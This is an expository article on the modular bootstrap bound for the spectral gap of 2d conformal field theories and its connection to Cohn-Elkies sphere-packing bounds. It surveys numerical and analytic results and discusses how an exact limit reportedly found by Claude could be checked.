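Σ ρ_Δ ω[Φ_Δ] = 0.

No term in this sum is negative, so each must be zero. The spectrum can therefore contain a dimension Δ only if ω[Φ_Δ] is zero. As a function of Δ, ω[Φ_Δ] usually crosses zero at the gap. At any zero above the gap, it must touch zero and turn back, because crossing would make it negative. Physicists call ω an *extremal functional* and the matching list of dimensions an *extremal spectrum*. Once the zeros have fixed the dimensions, the modular equation becomes a set of linear equations for the weights. *Constraints on Flavored 2d CFT Partition Functions* (2017) describes this method and notes that computers can handle only finitely many conditions at a time, so one has to hope that the spectra converge to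 a unique answer as the number of conditions grows.

### What extremal spectra look like

The smallest example comes from the simple form of Hellerman's argument, which counts all states and uses only the first and third derivatives. For c = 12, the vacuum energy is −1, and the argument shows that the first excited energy is at most 1.477. A list containing the vacuum and about 3.9 million states, all with energy 1.477, satisfies both derivative conditions exactly, so those two conditions cannot give a better limit. The list is not the spectrum of a CFT, which would have infinitely many different energies, and it already violates the condition from the fifth derivative.

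The extremal list gets longer as more derivatives are used. Each primary in it has two unknowns, its dimension and its weight, so 2k derivative conditions are usually enough to fix k primaries. Only odd derivatives give conditions, so the first 2k conditions go up to order 4k − 1. This fits Friedan and Keller's results, in which the bound improved noticeably at orders 3, 7, 11 and so on, but hardly at all at the odd orders in between.

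The extremal spectrum has a simple form at two central charges, c = 4 and c = 12. At c = 4, the bound converges to 1 and the dimensions are whole numbers. The theory of eight free fermions has exactly this spectrum, including the 248 primaries with Δ = 1. At c = 12, Hartman and colleagues cite a numerical bound that exceeds 2 by no more than 10^−30. The functional crosses zero at Δ = 2 and touches it at every higher whole number. Hartman and colleagues also proved that the bounds are exactly 1 and 2.

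At c = 12, the extremal energies are those of the monster theory, which has a vacuum with energy −1 followed by 196,884 states with energy 1. The monster theory has a central charge of 24 on one side and 0 on the other, but the spinless equation depends only on their sum, so it is the same for a theory with 12 on each side. *Modular Bootstrap Revisited* finds numerically that, with spins included, the gap is below c/8 + 1/2 for every c above 4, and so below 2 at c = 12. The monster spectrum has a gap of exactly 2, so no theory of the kind considered here, with equal central charges of 12, has this spectrum, even though all its weights are whole numbers.

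Fractional weights can also come from averaging real theories. If two CFTs have the same c, three quarters of one partition function plus one quarter of the other is also a solution with a single vacuum. Collier, Lin and Yin found such averages at c = 1. For most values of the gap, their method allowed up to 3/2 primaries at the lowest dimension. This is the average of a theory with two primaries there, weighted by 3/4, and a theory with none, weighted by 1/4.

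An average of two theories cannot have a larger gap than the one with the larger gap, because it includes the light primaries of both. The spinless bound at c = 1 is higher than the gap of every real theory, so it must come from a spectrum that is not an average of theories.

### The numerical search, 2013 to 2019

The modular problem has infinitely many inequalities, one for every dimension above the assumed gap, but an ordinary linear program can have only finitely many. Work on four-dimensional theories, such as *Bounds on 4D Conformal and Superconformal Field Theories* (2010), imposed the inequalities on a finite grid of dimensions and made the grid finer.

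Friedan and Keller avoided the grid. When a functional consists of derivatives at the self-dual point, its value on a primary is a polynomial in Δ times a positive exponential. The task is then to find a polynomial that is non-negative from some point x₁ onwards. Every such polynomial can take the form

p(x) = (a sum of squares) + (x − x₁) × (a sum of squares),

and a pair of matrices without negative eigenvalues encodes the two sums. Standard software can optimise over such matrices, a technique called semidefinite programming. The solver's answer is approximate, so Friedan and Keller reconstructed the polynomial afterwards and checked its signs at high precision. Each of their bounds is therefore a rigorous result for its value of c.

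They used derivatives up to order 43. A selection of their bounds shows how differently small and large central charges behave:

| Central charge | Order 3 | Order 7 | Order 15 | Order 23 | Order 43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.615 | 0.604 | 0.604 | 0.603 | 0.603 |
| 2 | 0.788 | 0.748 | 0.739 | 0.739 | 0.739 |
| 50 | 8.8 | 8.07 | 7.43 | 7.09 | 6.78 |

At c = 1 and c = 2, the bound converges at low order, but at c = 50 it is still falling at order 43. Friedan and Keller estimated from the trend that the c = 50 bound would converge to about 6.7. They did not estimate an optimal slope for large c.

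In 2016, Collier, Lin and Yin extended the spinless calculation to orders as high as 183, for example at central charge c = 60. For each c, they computed the bound at many maximum orders N. Where the bound had not yet converged, they fitted a linear or quadratic polynomial in 1/N and extrapolated to 1/N = 0. The fits were no longer reliable above c of about 100.

Within that range, the slope of the extrapolated bound fell steadily and dropped below 1/9 at c ≈ 75.5. They conjectured that it keeps falling for all c. If so, the slope at any finite c is an upper limit on the final slope. Since the bound cannot fall below (c − 1)/12, the final slope would lie between 1/12 and 1/9. For c = 1,200, those slopes correspond to dimensions of about 100 and 133. The conjecture is plausible, but the individual bounds do not prove that the fit in 1/N is accurate or that the trend continues beyond c = 100.

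In 2019 Nima Afkhami-Jeddi, Thomas Hartman and Amirhossein Tajdini found a much faster method. They treated the truncated modular equation as a closed system of polynomial equations and solved it directly for the dimensions and weights of the extremal spectrum. At order 43, this system has 22 unknowns, two for each of 11 primaries, whereas Friedan and Keller's two 22 by 22 matrices have 506 independent entries. A solution of the truncated equations does not always give a valid bound, so they also worked out the conditions under which it does.

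With this algorithm they computed the dimensions of more than a thousand operators and reached central charges of about 2,000, about 20 times higher than before. From these results they extrapolated a bound of about c/9.1 at large c, which Hartman and colleagues quote more precisely as c/9.08. This is near the upper end of the range conjectured in 2016. At c = 2,000, a slope of 1/9.08 gives a dimension of about 220, compared with 334 for Hellerman's bound and 167 for the BTZ threshold.

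### Why many derivatives and large c compete

The calculation involves two limits. The best bound at a given c requires infinitely many derivatives, and gravity becomes classical only as c goes to infinity. If c goes to infinity before the number of derivatives does, the slope returns to 1/6.

The reason is that derivatives at one point describe a function well only near that point, and at large c the partition function changes extremely fast. The vacuum's contribution is roughly e^(βc/12). For c = 1,200 this is e^(100β), and increasing β by 10 per cent from its self-dual value of 2π multiplies it by e^63, or about 10^27. The terms of a Taylor series for that change grow until about the 63rd, so a calculation that stops at order 43 accounts for almost none of the increase. At c = 12,000, a change of only 1 per cent in β causes the same problem.

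With a fixed number of derivatives, a functional therefore uses the modular equation in a window around β = 2π that shrinks as 1/c. To keep the window the same size, the number of derivatives has to grow at least in proportion to c. The available computing power therefore limits how large c can be, and beyond that limit the computed bound drifts back towards c/6. For the 2019 algorithm, this happened at around c = 2,000. A straight line fitted to data too far beyond the limit would have a slope that reflects the limited number of derivatives rather than the physics.

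Collier, Lin and Yin suspected that derivatives at the self-dual point were a poor choice of building blocks, so they examined the shape of their best functionals. At small c, they could approximate the functional well by combining the modular equation at two values of β, one of them complex. At c = 100, the functional looked more like an integral over a continuous range of β. The simplest formula of that type did not give a proof because it had the wrong sign for primaries of very high dimension. They hoped the numerical shape would eventually lead to an exact derivation.

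### The open problem

After 2019, the question was what number Δ_V(c)/c approaches as c goes to infinity. Numerical work suggested about 1/9.08, but an extrapolated decimal does not identify the exact number, and calculations at finitely many central charges cannot prove what the limit is. The limit had only been proven to lie between 1/12 and 1/8.503. Hartman and colleagues had derived the upper bound analytically and knew that their functional was not the best one.

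An exact answer required extending both halves of the toy problem's argument to arbitrarily large c. The first half is a family of functionals that excludes every slope above the claimed value, and the second is a family of spectra with non-negative weights whose gaps approach that value from below. The spectra did not have to belong to real theories, which made the problem easier than classifying CFTs, but they had to satisfy the modular equation at every β, not just at the finitely many orders a computer can check.

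Such an answer would still leave open the question of the largest possible gap in an actual CFT, which *The Spectral Edge at Large Central Charge and Black Hole Statistics* (October 2026) calls "the flagship question of the modular bootstrap program". The spinless optimum is a purely mathematical quantity that sets an upper limit on that gap. A very similar linear program bounds how densely spheres can pack, and *High-dimensional sphere packing and the modular bootstrap* (2020) continued the numerical work in that setting.

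## The same problem in sphere packing

The sphere packing problem asks for the greatest density, or fraction of space filled, that equal balls can reach without overlapping. In one dimension the balls are intervals, which can fill the whole line. In the plane, a honeycomb pattern of discs is densest and covers about 91 per cent. In three dimensions, the usual way of stacking oranges fills about 74 per cent. Johannes Kepler conjectured four centuries ago that no packing is denser, and Thomas Hales proved this in 1998 with a long computer calculation. Maryna Viazovska solved the problem in dimension 8 in 2016, and she and four colleagues then solved it in dimension 24.

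In most other dimensions nobody has a plausible guess for the best packing. The simplest candidates are lattice packings, which place a ball at every point of a regular grid. Periodic packings are more general, allowing several balls in each repeating cell. In high dimensions the densest packing may well have no lattice structure. Upper bounds are much harder to prove than lower bounds because they have to cover every possible arrangement, while a lower bound needs only one good packing.

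### The Cohn-Elkies bound

In 2003, Cohn and Elkies, in *New upper bounds on sphere packings I*, found a way to turn a single well-chosen function into a limit on all packings. Their method uses the Fourier transform, which describes a function f as a sum of waves. The transform f̂(y) is the strength of the wave with frequency y, where y, like position x, is a vector with d components. Suppose that in d dimensions f meets three conditions:

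- f(0) = f̂(0) > 0
- f(x) ≤ 0 whenever |x| ≥ r
- f̂(y) ≥ 0 for every y.

Then no packing in d dimensions has a density greater than the volume of a ball of radius r/2.

The proof is shortest for lattices. Take a lattice Λ whose repeating cell has volume V, slightly less than 1. The Poisson summation formula equates a sum over the lattice points with a sum over the frequencies that fit the lattice, which form a second lattice Λ*, the dual:

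Σ f(x) = (1/V) Σ f̂(y), with x in Λ and y in Λ*.

Suppose that every non-zero vector in Λ is longer than r. On the left, every term except f(0) is zero or negative, so the sum is at most f(0). On the right, no term is negative, so the sum is at least f̂(0)/V. Since f̂(0) equals f(0) and V is less than 1, the right side exceeds the left, which is impossible. The lattice must therefore contain a non-zero vector of length r or less, and this remains true as V approaches 1. Balls centred on the lattice points can therefore have a radius of at most r/2. With one ball per unit volume, the density is the volume of one ball.

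For a periodic packing, Cohn and Elkies summed over all pairs of centres. The terms on the right gain extra factors, but each factor is the square of an absolute value, so no term changes sign. Periodic packings come arbitrarily close to the greatest possible density, so the bound holds for all packings.

In one dimension, the following function gives the exact maximum density. Let f(x) be 1 − |x| between −1 and 1, and zero elsewhere. Its transform is (sin πy/πy)², which is never negative, and f is zero from r = 1 onwards. The bound is the length of an interval of radius 1/2, which is 1, and a packing reaches it because intervals can fill the line.

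The logic is the same as in the modular bootstrap. The unknowns are the numbers of pairs of centres at each distance, which cannot be negative, and f corresponds to the functional. The proof uses only these distances. It ignores, for example, how three neighbouring balls fit together, so even the best f need not give the true maximum density.

In dimensions 8 and 24, however, it comes very close. Using functions they found by computer, Cohn and Elkies obtained bounds only 1.000001 and 1.0007071 times the densities of the best known packings. The previous bounds were 1.01216 and 1.27241 times those densities. Cohn and Elkies conjectured that perfect functions exist in both dimensions.

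### Translating distances into scaling dimensions

Sixteen years later, Hartman and colleagues found that physicists had been solving nearly the same linear program. The two programs match exactly for CFTs with U(1)^c symmetry, which is larger than Virasoro symmetry. A theory of c free massless fields has this symmetry, with one conserved current for each field's left-moving waves and one for its right-moving waves.

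A larger symmetry produces larger families. Under U(1)^c, a primary of dimension Δ and its descendants contribute

q^(Δ − c/12) / [(1 − q)(1 − q²)(1 − q³) ···]^(2c)

to the partition function, where q = e^(−β) as before. The vacuum follows the same formula with Δ = 0. All families therefore share one factor, which can be divided out of the modular equation. What remains is

Σ ρ_Δ e^(−βΔ) = (2π/β)^c Σ ρ_Δ e^(−4π²Δ/β),

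where the sums include the vacuum, with ρ₀ = 1.

Now take a lattice in d dimensions with one point per unit volume and give each point x the weight e^(−β|x|²/2). Poisson summation leads to

Σ e^(−β|x|²/2) = (2π/β)^(d/2) Σ e^(−4π²|y|²/(2β)).

If the lattice and its dual contain vectors of the same lengths, this is the modular equation with

d = 2c and Δ = r²/2.

The number of primaries ρ_Δ becomes the number of lattice points at distance r from the origin, and the spectral gap becomes half the square of the shortest distance. An upper limit on the gap therefore limits how far apart the centres can be, which in turn limits the density.

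A general packing satisfies a weaker equation, in which the coefficients on the right may differ from those on the left. To bound all packings, Cohn and Elkies therefore need separate conditions on f and f̂. The bootstrap needs only one function, g = f̂ − f, which changes sign under the Fourier transform. If f satisfies the three conditions above, then g is zero at the origin and non-negative from r onwards, so it is a valid functional for the bootstrap. This makes the U(1)^c bootstrap bound at least as strong as the packing bound. Cohn and Elkies conjectured that one can also recover a suitable f from the best g. *High-dimensional sphere packing and the modular bootstrap* reports neither a proof nor a counterexample, and a matching f exists for every g constructed explicitly by 2019.

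The correspondence links two sets of inequalities, but it does not turn a packing into a CFT. Some lattices do define CFTs, but Hartman and colleagues did not need that construction and considered it a less natural connection. Taking spin into account gives stronger bounds for CFTs, but these bounds do not apply to packings, because some known packings would violate them.

### Two cases by hand

For c = 4, the matching packing problem is in eight dimensions, and the best lattice is E₈. It consists of all points whose eight coordinates are either all whole numbers or all halves of odd numbers, and in both cases add up to an even number. Its shortest non-zero vectors are of two kinds. Some have two coordinates equal to ±1 and six equal to 0, which gives 112 vectors. The others have all coordinates equal to ±1/2 with an even number of minus signs, which gives 128. All 240 have squared length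 2, so

Δ₁ = 2/2 = 1.

The balls have radius √2/2, and the lattice has one point per unit volume. A ball of radius R in eight dimensions has volume π⁴R⁸/24, so the density is

(π⁴/24) × (1/16) = π⁴/384 ≈ 0.2537.

One can also check the modular equation numerically. Multiplied by (β/2π)^(c/2), the sum over primaries is unchanged by the exchange of cycles, so its slope at β = 2π must vanish:

Σ ρ_Δ (c/2 − 2πΔ) e^(−2πΔ) = 0.

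*Bootstrapping Euclidean Lattices* (Bertucci and Bonifacio, 2026) lists the number of E₈ vectors at each length: 240 with Δ = 1, then 2,160 with Δ = 2 and 6,720 with Δ = 3. The vacuum contributes 2 to the sum, and these three shells contribute −1.9197, −0.0796 and −0.0007, so the total is zero to four decimal places.

The theory of eight free fermions, which has the extremal spectrum at c = 4, has 248 Virasoro primaries with Δ = 1. Eight of these are currents, four left-moving and four right-moving, which are descendants of the vacuum under the larger symmetry U(1)^c. The other 240 correspond to the shortest vectors of E₈.

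For c = 12, the packing problem is in 24 dimensions. The best packing comes from the Leech lattice, whose 196,560 shortest vectors have length 2. This gives Δ₁ = 4/2 = 2. The balls have radius 1, and the density is π¹²/12!, or about 0.0019.

The Leech lattice also accounts for the monster theory's 196,884 operators of dimension 2. Of these, 196,560 match the shortest vectors, and the other 324 match descendants of the vacuum under the larger symmetry. The partition function built from the Leech lattice also has 24 states with Δ = 1, the currents, which would count as primaries in the Virasoro problem. They have energy Δ − c/12 = 0, so they add the constant 24 to the partition function. A constant does not change when the cycles are exchanged, so one can subtract it and still satisfy the modular equation. The result is the monster theory's partition function, which has a Virasoro gap of 2.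 This is why both versions of the problem have the same answer at c = 12.

### Viazovska's functions

The lattices show that gaps of 1 and 2 are possible. Proving that nothing larger is possible requires the perfect functions that Cohn and Elkies had conjectured. It was already clear where these functions must be zero, because f must vanish at every distance between two lattice points, just as an extremal functional vanishes on its spectrum. In eight dimensions, f must cross zero at r = √2 and touch it at √4, √6 and so on. Its transform f̂ must touch zero at all of these distances.

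The difficulty is to control f and f̂ together, since any adjustment to one changes the other. Viazovska wrote f as h − g, where the Fourier transform leaves h unchanged and reverses the sign of g. For each part she tried the form

sin²(πr²/2) × ∫ φ(t) e^(−πr²t) dt,

with t running from zero to infinity and a different φ for each part. The first factor touches zero whenever r² is an even number, which supplies the required zeros. The second is a mixture of Gaussian curves. The Fourier transform of a Gaussian is another Gaussian, with t replaced by 1/t, so the conditions on h and g become rules for how φ changes under that replacement and under certain shifts. Number theorists have long studied functions that obey such rules, called modular forms, and Viazovska could build φ from known examples.

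The sin² factor also has zeros that f should not have. At r = √2 it touches zero without changing sign, but f must change sign there. It also vanishes at the origin, where f must be positive. The integral corrects both problems. For large t, φ contains a term that grows like e^(2πt), which makes the integral behave like 1/(r² − 2) near r = √2 and cancels one of the two zeros there. In h, φ also contains a term proportional to t, which produces 1/r⁴ near the origin and cancels both zeros there. Once the signs are checked, the resulting f proves that no packing in eight dimensions is denser than E₈. The same approach with other modular forms works for the Leech lattice.

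The same year, Dalimil Mazáč found exact functionals for a bootstrap problem about four operators on a line, without sphere packing in mind. Hartman and colleagues later discovered that these functionals, translated to c = 4 and c = 12, are exactly the g parts of the functions for E₈ and the Leech lattice.

### A bound for theories with only Virasoro symmetry

Mazáč's functionals also apply to the Virasoro problem, the one that matters for gravity. To use them there, Hartman and colleagues had to relate a torus to four points. Two copies of a CFT on a sphere can be joined by placing four *twist operators* on the sphere. A path around one of these operators leads from one copy to the other, and the joined copies form a torus. Each twist operator has dimension c/8. The rectangular tori of the spinless bootstrap correspond to four points on a line, and a number z between 0 and 1 describes their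 spacing. The square torus has z = 1/2, and exchanging the torus's two cycles replaces z with 1 − z.

For four identical operators of dimension Δ_φ on a line, Mazáč had shown that the largest possible gap is 2Δ_φ + 1. With Δ_φ = c/8, this is c/4 + 1. A primary of the original theory appears in both copies, so its dimension counts double, and the limit on the original gap is half as large:

Δ₁ ≤ c/8 + 1/2.

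Each torus family is a sum, with positive coefficients, of families from the four-point problem, so a functional that is non-negative on the four-point families is also non-negative on the torus families. Only the vacuum needs a separate check, and the functional's value there has the right sign for c between 1 and 4 and for c of 12 or more. At c = 4 and c = 12, that value is zero and the bound is the best possible.

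At larger c, the functional gives a positive number for the vacuum, whereas an optimal one would give zero. Hartman and colleagues used this slack. They added a multiple of a second functional that is negative on the vacuum, and chose the multiple so that the vacuum's total vanished at large c. To find the resulting slope, they used the fact that for large c a single value of z dominates the functional's action on each family. For the vacuum this value is about 0.888, for a family at the BTZ threshold Δ = c/12 it is 1/2, and for Δ = c/8 it is 0. The new functional stays non-negative down to the family whose z is the mirror image of the vacuum's, 1 − 0.888 = 0.112. That family has Δ = 0.1176c, so at large c

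Δ₁ ≲ c/8.503.

Hellerman derived his bound from a similar reflection, but in energy instead of z. For c = 1,200, his bound is about 200 and the new one is about 141. The new bound was the first to improve on Hellerman's slope without extrapolating numerical results.

The same calculation for U(1)^c gives c/8.856. The slopes differ because the vacuum's descendants grow in number at different rates under the two symmetries. Under U(1)^c, the descendants are the excitations of c free fields, and at high energy their number already grows at the exponential rate required by Cardy's formula. The number of primaries then only has to grow like a power of Δ. With only Virasoro symmetry, the number of descendants grows at the rate Cardy's formula gives for c = 1, so almost all the heavy states must come from other primaries and their descendants.

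The gap also means something different in the two problems. A theory with U(1)^c symmetry always has currents with Δ = 1, so its Virasoro gap is never larger than 1, however sparse its other primaries are. A result about sphere packing therefore has no direct implications for pure gravity, and the Virasoro slope, whose exact value Claude later found, has to be calculated separately.

### What a slope means for packings

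A slope in the U(1)^c problem determines how fast the density bound falls with dimension. A ball of radius r/2 in d = 2c dimensions has volume (π^c/c!)(r/2)^(2c), and since r² = 2Δ₁, the density is at most

(π^c/c!)(Δ₁/2)^c.

For large c, c! is roughly (c/e)^c. If Δ₁ ≈ c/κ, the bound becomes

(πe/2κ)^c.

For example, κ = 8.856 gives a bound of about 0.482^c. Each unit of c corresponds to two dimensions, so the bound shrinks by a factor of about 0.694 per dimension, or as 2^(−0.526d) in d dimensions.

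Grigory Kabatyanskii and Vladimir Levenshtein had already done better in 1978. They used linear programming to bound how many points fit on the surface of a sphere if every two must be at least a given angle apart. From this they deduced that the density of a packing is at most about 2^(−0.59906d), which corresponds to κ ≈ 9.797. Cohn and Zhao (2012), in *Sphere packing bounds via spherical codes*, proved that the best Cohn-Elkies function always gives a bound at least as good. Physicists translated this theorem into a rigorous bound on the U(1)^c gap, which is at most about c/9.797 at large c.

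Whether the Cohn-Elkies method could improve on the exponent remained unclear. In 2020 Nima Afkhami-Jeddi, Henry Cohn, Thomas Hartman, David de Laat and Amirhossein Tajdini applied the fast algorithm from the Virasoro problem to U(1)^c and reached c = 2,048, or 4,096 dimensions. *High-dimensional sphere packing and the modular bootstrap* compares their results with those of the 1978 method. If the density bound is written as 2^(−ad), the exponents a are:

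| Dimension d | Central charge c | Kabatyanskii-Levenshtein | Best Cohn-Elkies function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 0.0488 | 0.2474 |
| 64 | 32 | 0.4195 | 0.4610 |
| 512 | 256 | 0.5475 | 0.5582 |
| 4,096 | 2,048 | 0.5851 | 0.5912 |
| Limit | Limit | 0.5991 | 0.6044 (extrapolated) |

In 4,096 dimensions, the small difference between the exponents makes the newer density bound more than 30 million times lower. The difference between the exponents shrinks as d grows and could approach zero. But over the last three doublings of the dimension it shrank by 0.0026, 0.0014 and 0.0007, roughly half as much each time. If that pattern continues, the difference would settle at about 0.0054.

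The extrapolated exponent, 0.6044 ± 0.0001, corresponds to κ ≈ 9.869, which is close to π² ≈ 9.8696. The five researchers conjectured that the slope is exactly 1/π², which would make the density bound fall by a factor of √(e/2π) per dimension. They liked the formula's simplicity but admitted that four digits were far too few to settle it, and wrote that they had "no great faith in this conjecture". Vanoni, Guo and Torquato (2026), in *Analysis of Conjectural Improvements to Minkowski's Lower Bound*, give the best Cohn-Elkies exponent as 0.6044005, which agrees with the conjectured formula in all seven digits.

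The numerical solutions also show that the improvement over a slope of 1/8 comes from the lowest dimensions in the extremal spectrum. At large c, the high dimensions are very close to an evenly spaced sequence, n + (c − 4)/8 for whole numbers n, but the lowest ones fall below it. At c = 128, the sequence would start at 16.5, but the computed gap is about 14.64. If the lowest dimension were on the sequence, the bound would be c/8 + 1/2, the same as from Mazáč's functional.

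According to *The entrywise calculus and dimension-free positivity preservers* (2025), mathematicians had until recently improved Kabatyanskii and Levenshtein's 1978 bound only by constant factors. Such improvements do not change the exponent. In September 2026, Murtagh reported in *OpenAI cracks the hidden math* that OpenAI had broken a 48-year-old barrier in high-dimensional sphere packing. A barrier of that age would date from 1978, the same year as the bound.

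### How far the bound is from real packings

Even the best Cohn-Elkies function leaves a wide gap between the upper and lower bounds on packing density in high dimensions. An averaging argument that goes back to Hermann Minkowski shows that packings with a density of at least 2^(−d) exist. Later work, including a recent advance by Boaz Klartag, has raised this lower bound, but *Sphere Packings in Higher Dimension (after Boaz Klartag)* (2026) notes that an exponential gap to the upper bounds remains. The ratio of 2^(−0.6044d) to 2^(−d) grows by a factor of about 1.32 with each added dimension.

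It is not certain whether the upper or lower bound on density is further from the truth. Salvatore Torquato and Frank Stillinger conjectured that disordered packings with densities of about 2^(−0.7787d) exist, far denser than any proven to exist. Vanoni and colleagues considered all statistical patterns of distances that satisfy the basic two-point conditions, meaning that neither the pattern nor its Fourier counterpart is ever negative. Such patterns reach the Cohn-Elkies exponent of 0.6044. They are the packing version of an extremal spectrum, and as with CFTs, a pattern that satisfies the conditions may not correspond to any actual packing.

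In many dimensions one can show that it does not. In a packing, the weight of the shortest distance is the average number of balls that touch a given ball. This average can be a fraction, so fractional weights don't rule out a packing as they do a CFT, but geometry limits how large the average can be. In four dimensions the extremal solution requires an average of 26.43 touching balls, while at most 24 can fit. Afkhami-Jeddi and his co-authors made the same comparison in every dimension up to 250. Apart from dimensions 1, 2, 8 and 24, it failed to exclude a perfect packing only in 180, 181 and 192, and they saw no sign of one there either. Their argument relies on numerical optimisation, so it is strong evidence but not a proof.

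The dual linear program gives rigorous limits on how low a Cohn-Elkies bound can go in a particular dimension. Any list of distances with non-negative weights, whose Fourier transform also has non-negative weights, provides such a limit. Jumagulov (2026), in *A dual linear programming bound for sphere packing in dimension 36*, built such a list from modular forms, checked in exact arithmetic that its first 800 coefficients are non-negative, and proved the same for all later ones. The list shows that in dimension 36 no Cohn-Elkies function can give a bound less than 32.91 times the density of the best known packing. Either much denser packings exist in that dimension or the method's best bound is far above the true maximum density.

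A factor of 33 in density corresponds to a much smaller difference in the bootstrap. Density scales as the 36th power of distance in this dimension, so the factor corresponds to a shortest distance only about 10 per cent longer. In the bootstrap at c = 18, that is a gap about 21 per cent larger.

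## What Claude proved

In its summary of the result, Anthropic writes that Claude found "the exact limit of the simplest version" of the modular bootstrap, meaning the best bound on the spectral gap that can be proved with that version. The summary does not include the value of the bound, which symmetry Claude assumed, whether the result covers every central charge or only large ones, or how the proof works. Anthropic leaves these details to the body of the post and to a preprint on Hexagon, a repository for research in mathematics and theoretical computer science.

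The link to quantum gravity suggests that the problem is the version with only Virasoro symmetry. Earlier work had already narrowed the answer for that version to a fairly small range.

### Where the exact value can lie

In October 2026, *The Spectral Edge at Large Central Charge and Black Hole Statistics* still listed the proven bound and the numerical extrapolation from 2019 as the best results at large c. The table compares them with Hellerman's bound and the black hole threshold at c = 1,200, using only the leading terms.

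| Result | Leading term | Value at c = 1,200 | Multiple of the BTZ threshold | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hellerman's bound (2009) | c/6 | 200 | 2 | Proof |
| Hartman and colleagues' bound (2019) | c/8.503 | 141 | 1.41 | Proof |
| Numerical bound (2019) | c/9.08 | 132 | 1.32 | Extrapolation |
| BTZ threshold, below which the method cannot go | c/12 | 100 | 1 | Proof |

The exact limit must therefore lie between 100 and 141 at this central charge. A value close to 132 would confirm the extrapolation and fit the general belief among physicists that the modular bootstrap could not do much better than c/9.1. A much lower value would mean the slope keeps falling well beyond c = 2,000, roughly where the numerical work stopped. A value above 133 would contradict the 2016 conjecture, which puts the final slope below 1/9.

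A formula for every central charge would also have to give exactly 1 at c = 4 and exactly 2 at c = 12, the two cases that Hartman and colleagues had solved. In slides on that work, Rastelli writes the extremal partition function as the cube root of j at c = 4 and as j − 744 at c = 12, where j is a standard modular-invariant function in number theory.

The straight line through these two points, c/8 + 1/2, cannot be the exact bound for all c. At c = 1 it gives 0.625, but Friedan and Keller had already proved a bound of about 0.603. At large c, its slope of 1/8 is steeper than the proven 1/8.503. The exact bound is therefore not linear in c, and knowing its slope at large c would not determine it at smaller c.

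### Consequences for sphere packing

An exact limit for the Virasoro problem would not directly change any bound on sphere packing, because the two linear programs match only for theories with U(1)^c symmetry.

An exact limit for U(1)^c at large c would settle the conjecture that the slope there is 1/π². It would also show the most the Cohn-Elkies method could achieve in high dimensions, since no Cohn-Elkies function can do better than the bootstrap.

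To prove a new upper bound on packing density from that limit, someone would also have to convert the new functionals into functions that meet the Cohn-Elkies conditions. Without that conversion, the bootstrap result would only limit what the Cohn-Elkies method can achieve.

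## How the result was produced, checked and received

Anthropic's post of 17 November has a note on Claude's methods before the two results. News reports of these methods deal with the Hawking-Page calculation. Reed (2026) wrote in *Claude Fable 5.2 solves two black-hole problems* that Claude ran "a small research group of copies of itself", did almost every part of the calculation on its own and checked the mathematics against known results. Reed does not give the number of copies, their roles, the running time or the cost. The article also does not describe the modular bootstrap problem, so it would be a guess to say that Claude worked on both problems in the same way.

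EconoTimes also covers only the Hawking-Page preprint. According to that preprint, a physicist checked several known cases, and a second Claude calculation reached the same result by a different method. This is a strong check on a calculation that ends in a single coefficient, because two different methods are unlikely to produce the same wrong number. The bootstrap result also comes down to a number or a formula, but it needs more checking than this, because calling it the exact limit means that no functional can prove a stronger bound, including functionals nobody has tried.

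### Checking the proof itself

A reader can check a proof of this kind without knowing how Claude found it. Some mathematical results are especially easy to check this way. *Epi* (2026), a paper about an AI research agent of that name, presents an eight-by-eight table of numbers, each at most 1 in absolute value. However one assigns plus and minus signs to the columns, some row adds up to at least 5 in absolute value. There are only 256 ways to assign the signs, so a computer can check the claim by trying them all, whether a person or a machine found the table.

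The same paper gives exact lists of numbers that limit how low a Cohn-Elkies bound on sphere packing can go. In dimensions 10 and 11, even the best Cohn-Elkies bound is higher than an upper bound on the density that mathematicians had already proved by other means, so no Cohn-Elkies function can give the true maximum density there.

The modular bootstrap is harder to check because it has infinitely many conditions. A functional must be non-negative at every dimension above the gap, and a computer that tested it up to Δ = 10,000 could miss a negative value further on. The simplest formula that Collier, Lin and Yin tried in 2016 did fail at very high dimensions. The matching spectrum must satisfy the modular equation at every temperature, and none of its infinitely many weights may be negative. Testing the first thousand weights by computer would catch many mistakes, but the remaining weights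 need a written argument.

### Comparison with known numbers

Comparing an answer with known numerical bounds is quick and can show that it's wrong without anyone reading the proof. At c = 50, for example, Friedan and Keller proved that the gap is at most 6.78, so any higher value for the exact limit would be wrong.

The exact limit also cannot be lower than (c − 1)/12, which *Constraining the spectral gap of 2d CFTs just above c=1* (2026) derives from the spectrum of a single free field. At c = 50 this lower bound is 49/12, or about 4.08, and a proposed exact limit outside the range from 4.08 to 6.78 must be wrong.

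Agreement with numerical work is weaker evidence than disagreement. At c = 2,000, slopes of 1/9.08 and 1/9.09 give gaps of 220.26 and 220.02. The difference of 0.24 is smaller than the constant term in Hellerman's bound, 0.47, and the exact bound may well contain a constant of similar size. A single numerical value, however accurate, therefore cannot distinguish between the two slopes. Distinguishing them requires values at many central charges and an assumption about how the bound approaches a straight line.

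Some numerical bounds are also much closer to the exact answer than others. *Maximizing the spectral gap for free bosonic CFTs* (2026) covers free-field theories that correspond to a special class of lattices, the Narain lattices. For c = 2, an earlier numerical bound exceeds the exact value of 2/3 by only 2 × 10⁻¹¹. For c = 3, the same method gives 0.8227, almost 10 per cent above the expected value of 3/4. Liam Fitzpatrick and Wei Li had lowered the bound to 0.750746, but only by adding assumptions that some theories in the class do not satisfy. The 2026 paper then proved the exact bound for the whole class, using the algebra of the lattices and no numerical approximation.

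Numerical results sometimes contradict each other. In the paper on theories just above c = 1, the upper limits from functionals fall below the gaps that a separate search for spectra seemed to allow, for c below about 1.02. Two exact calculations could not disagree in this way, but the search stopped at Δ = 6, while the best functionals used higher dimensions. If an exact formula conflicted with one of these curves, one would first have to check where the numerical calculation had been cut off.

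Numerical work can also help someone find a proof. *Cutting corners* (2026) deals with a related problem called the rectangle bootstrap. In that work, a computer search gave substantial evidence that a particular solution was the best possible, and the researchers then found an exact functional by using the numerical one as a guide.

### Deriving the result a second time

The bootstrap includes a partial second derivation, because the functionals give an upper limit and the spectra give a lower one. A mistake in one half that pushed the upper limit below the lower one would create an obvious contradiction, and the proof would be incomplete if the two limits did not meet.

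A mistake that affects both halves is harder to notice. If someone used the formula for an ordinary family of states for the vacuum too, and so left out the factor (1 − q)², the vacuum would have two descendants at Δ = 1 that do not exist. Functionals and spectra based on this formula could still agree perfectly, but they would solve a different problem. At c = 1 it would be the U(1) problem, which corresponds to packing discs in the plane. The honeycomb packing gives a gap of 1/√3, or about 0.577, whereas the numerical bound for the Virasoro problem converges to about 0.603, so a comparison with known numbers would reveal the error.

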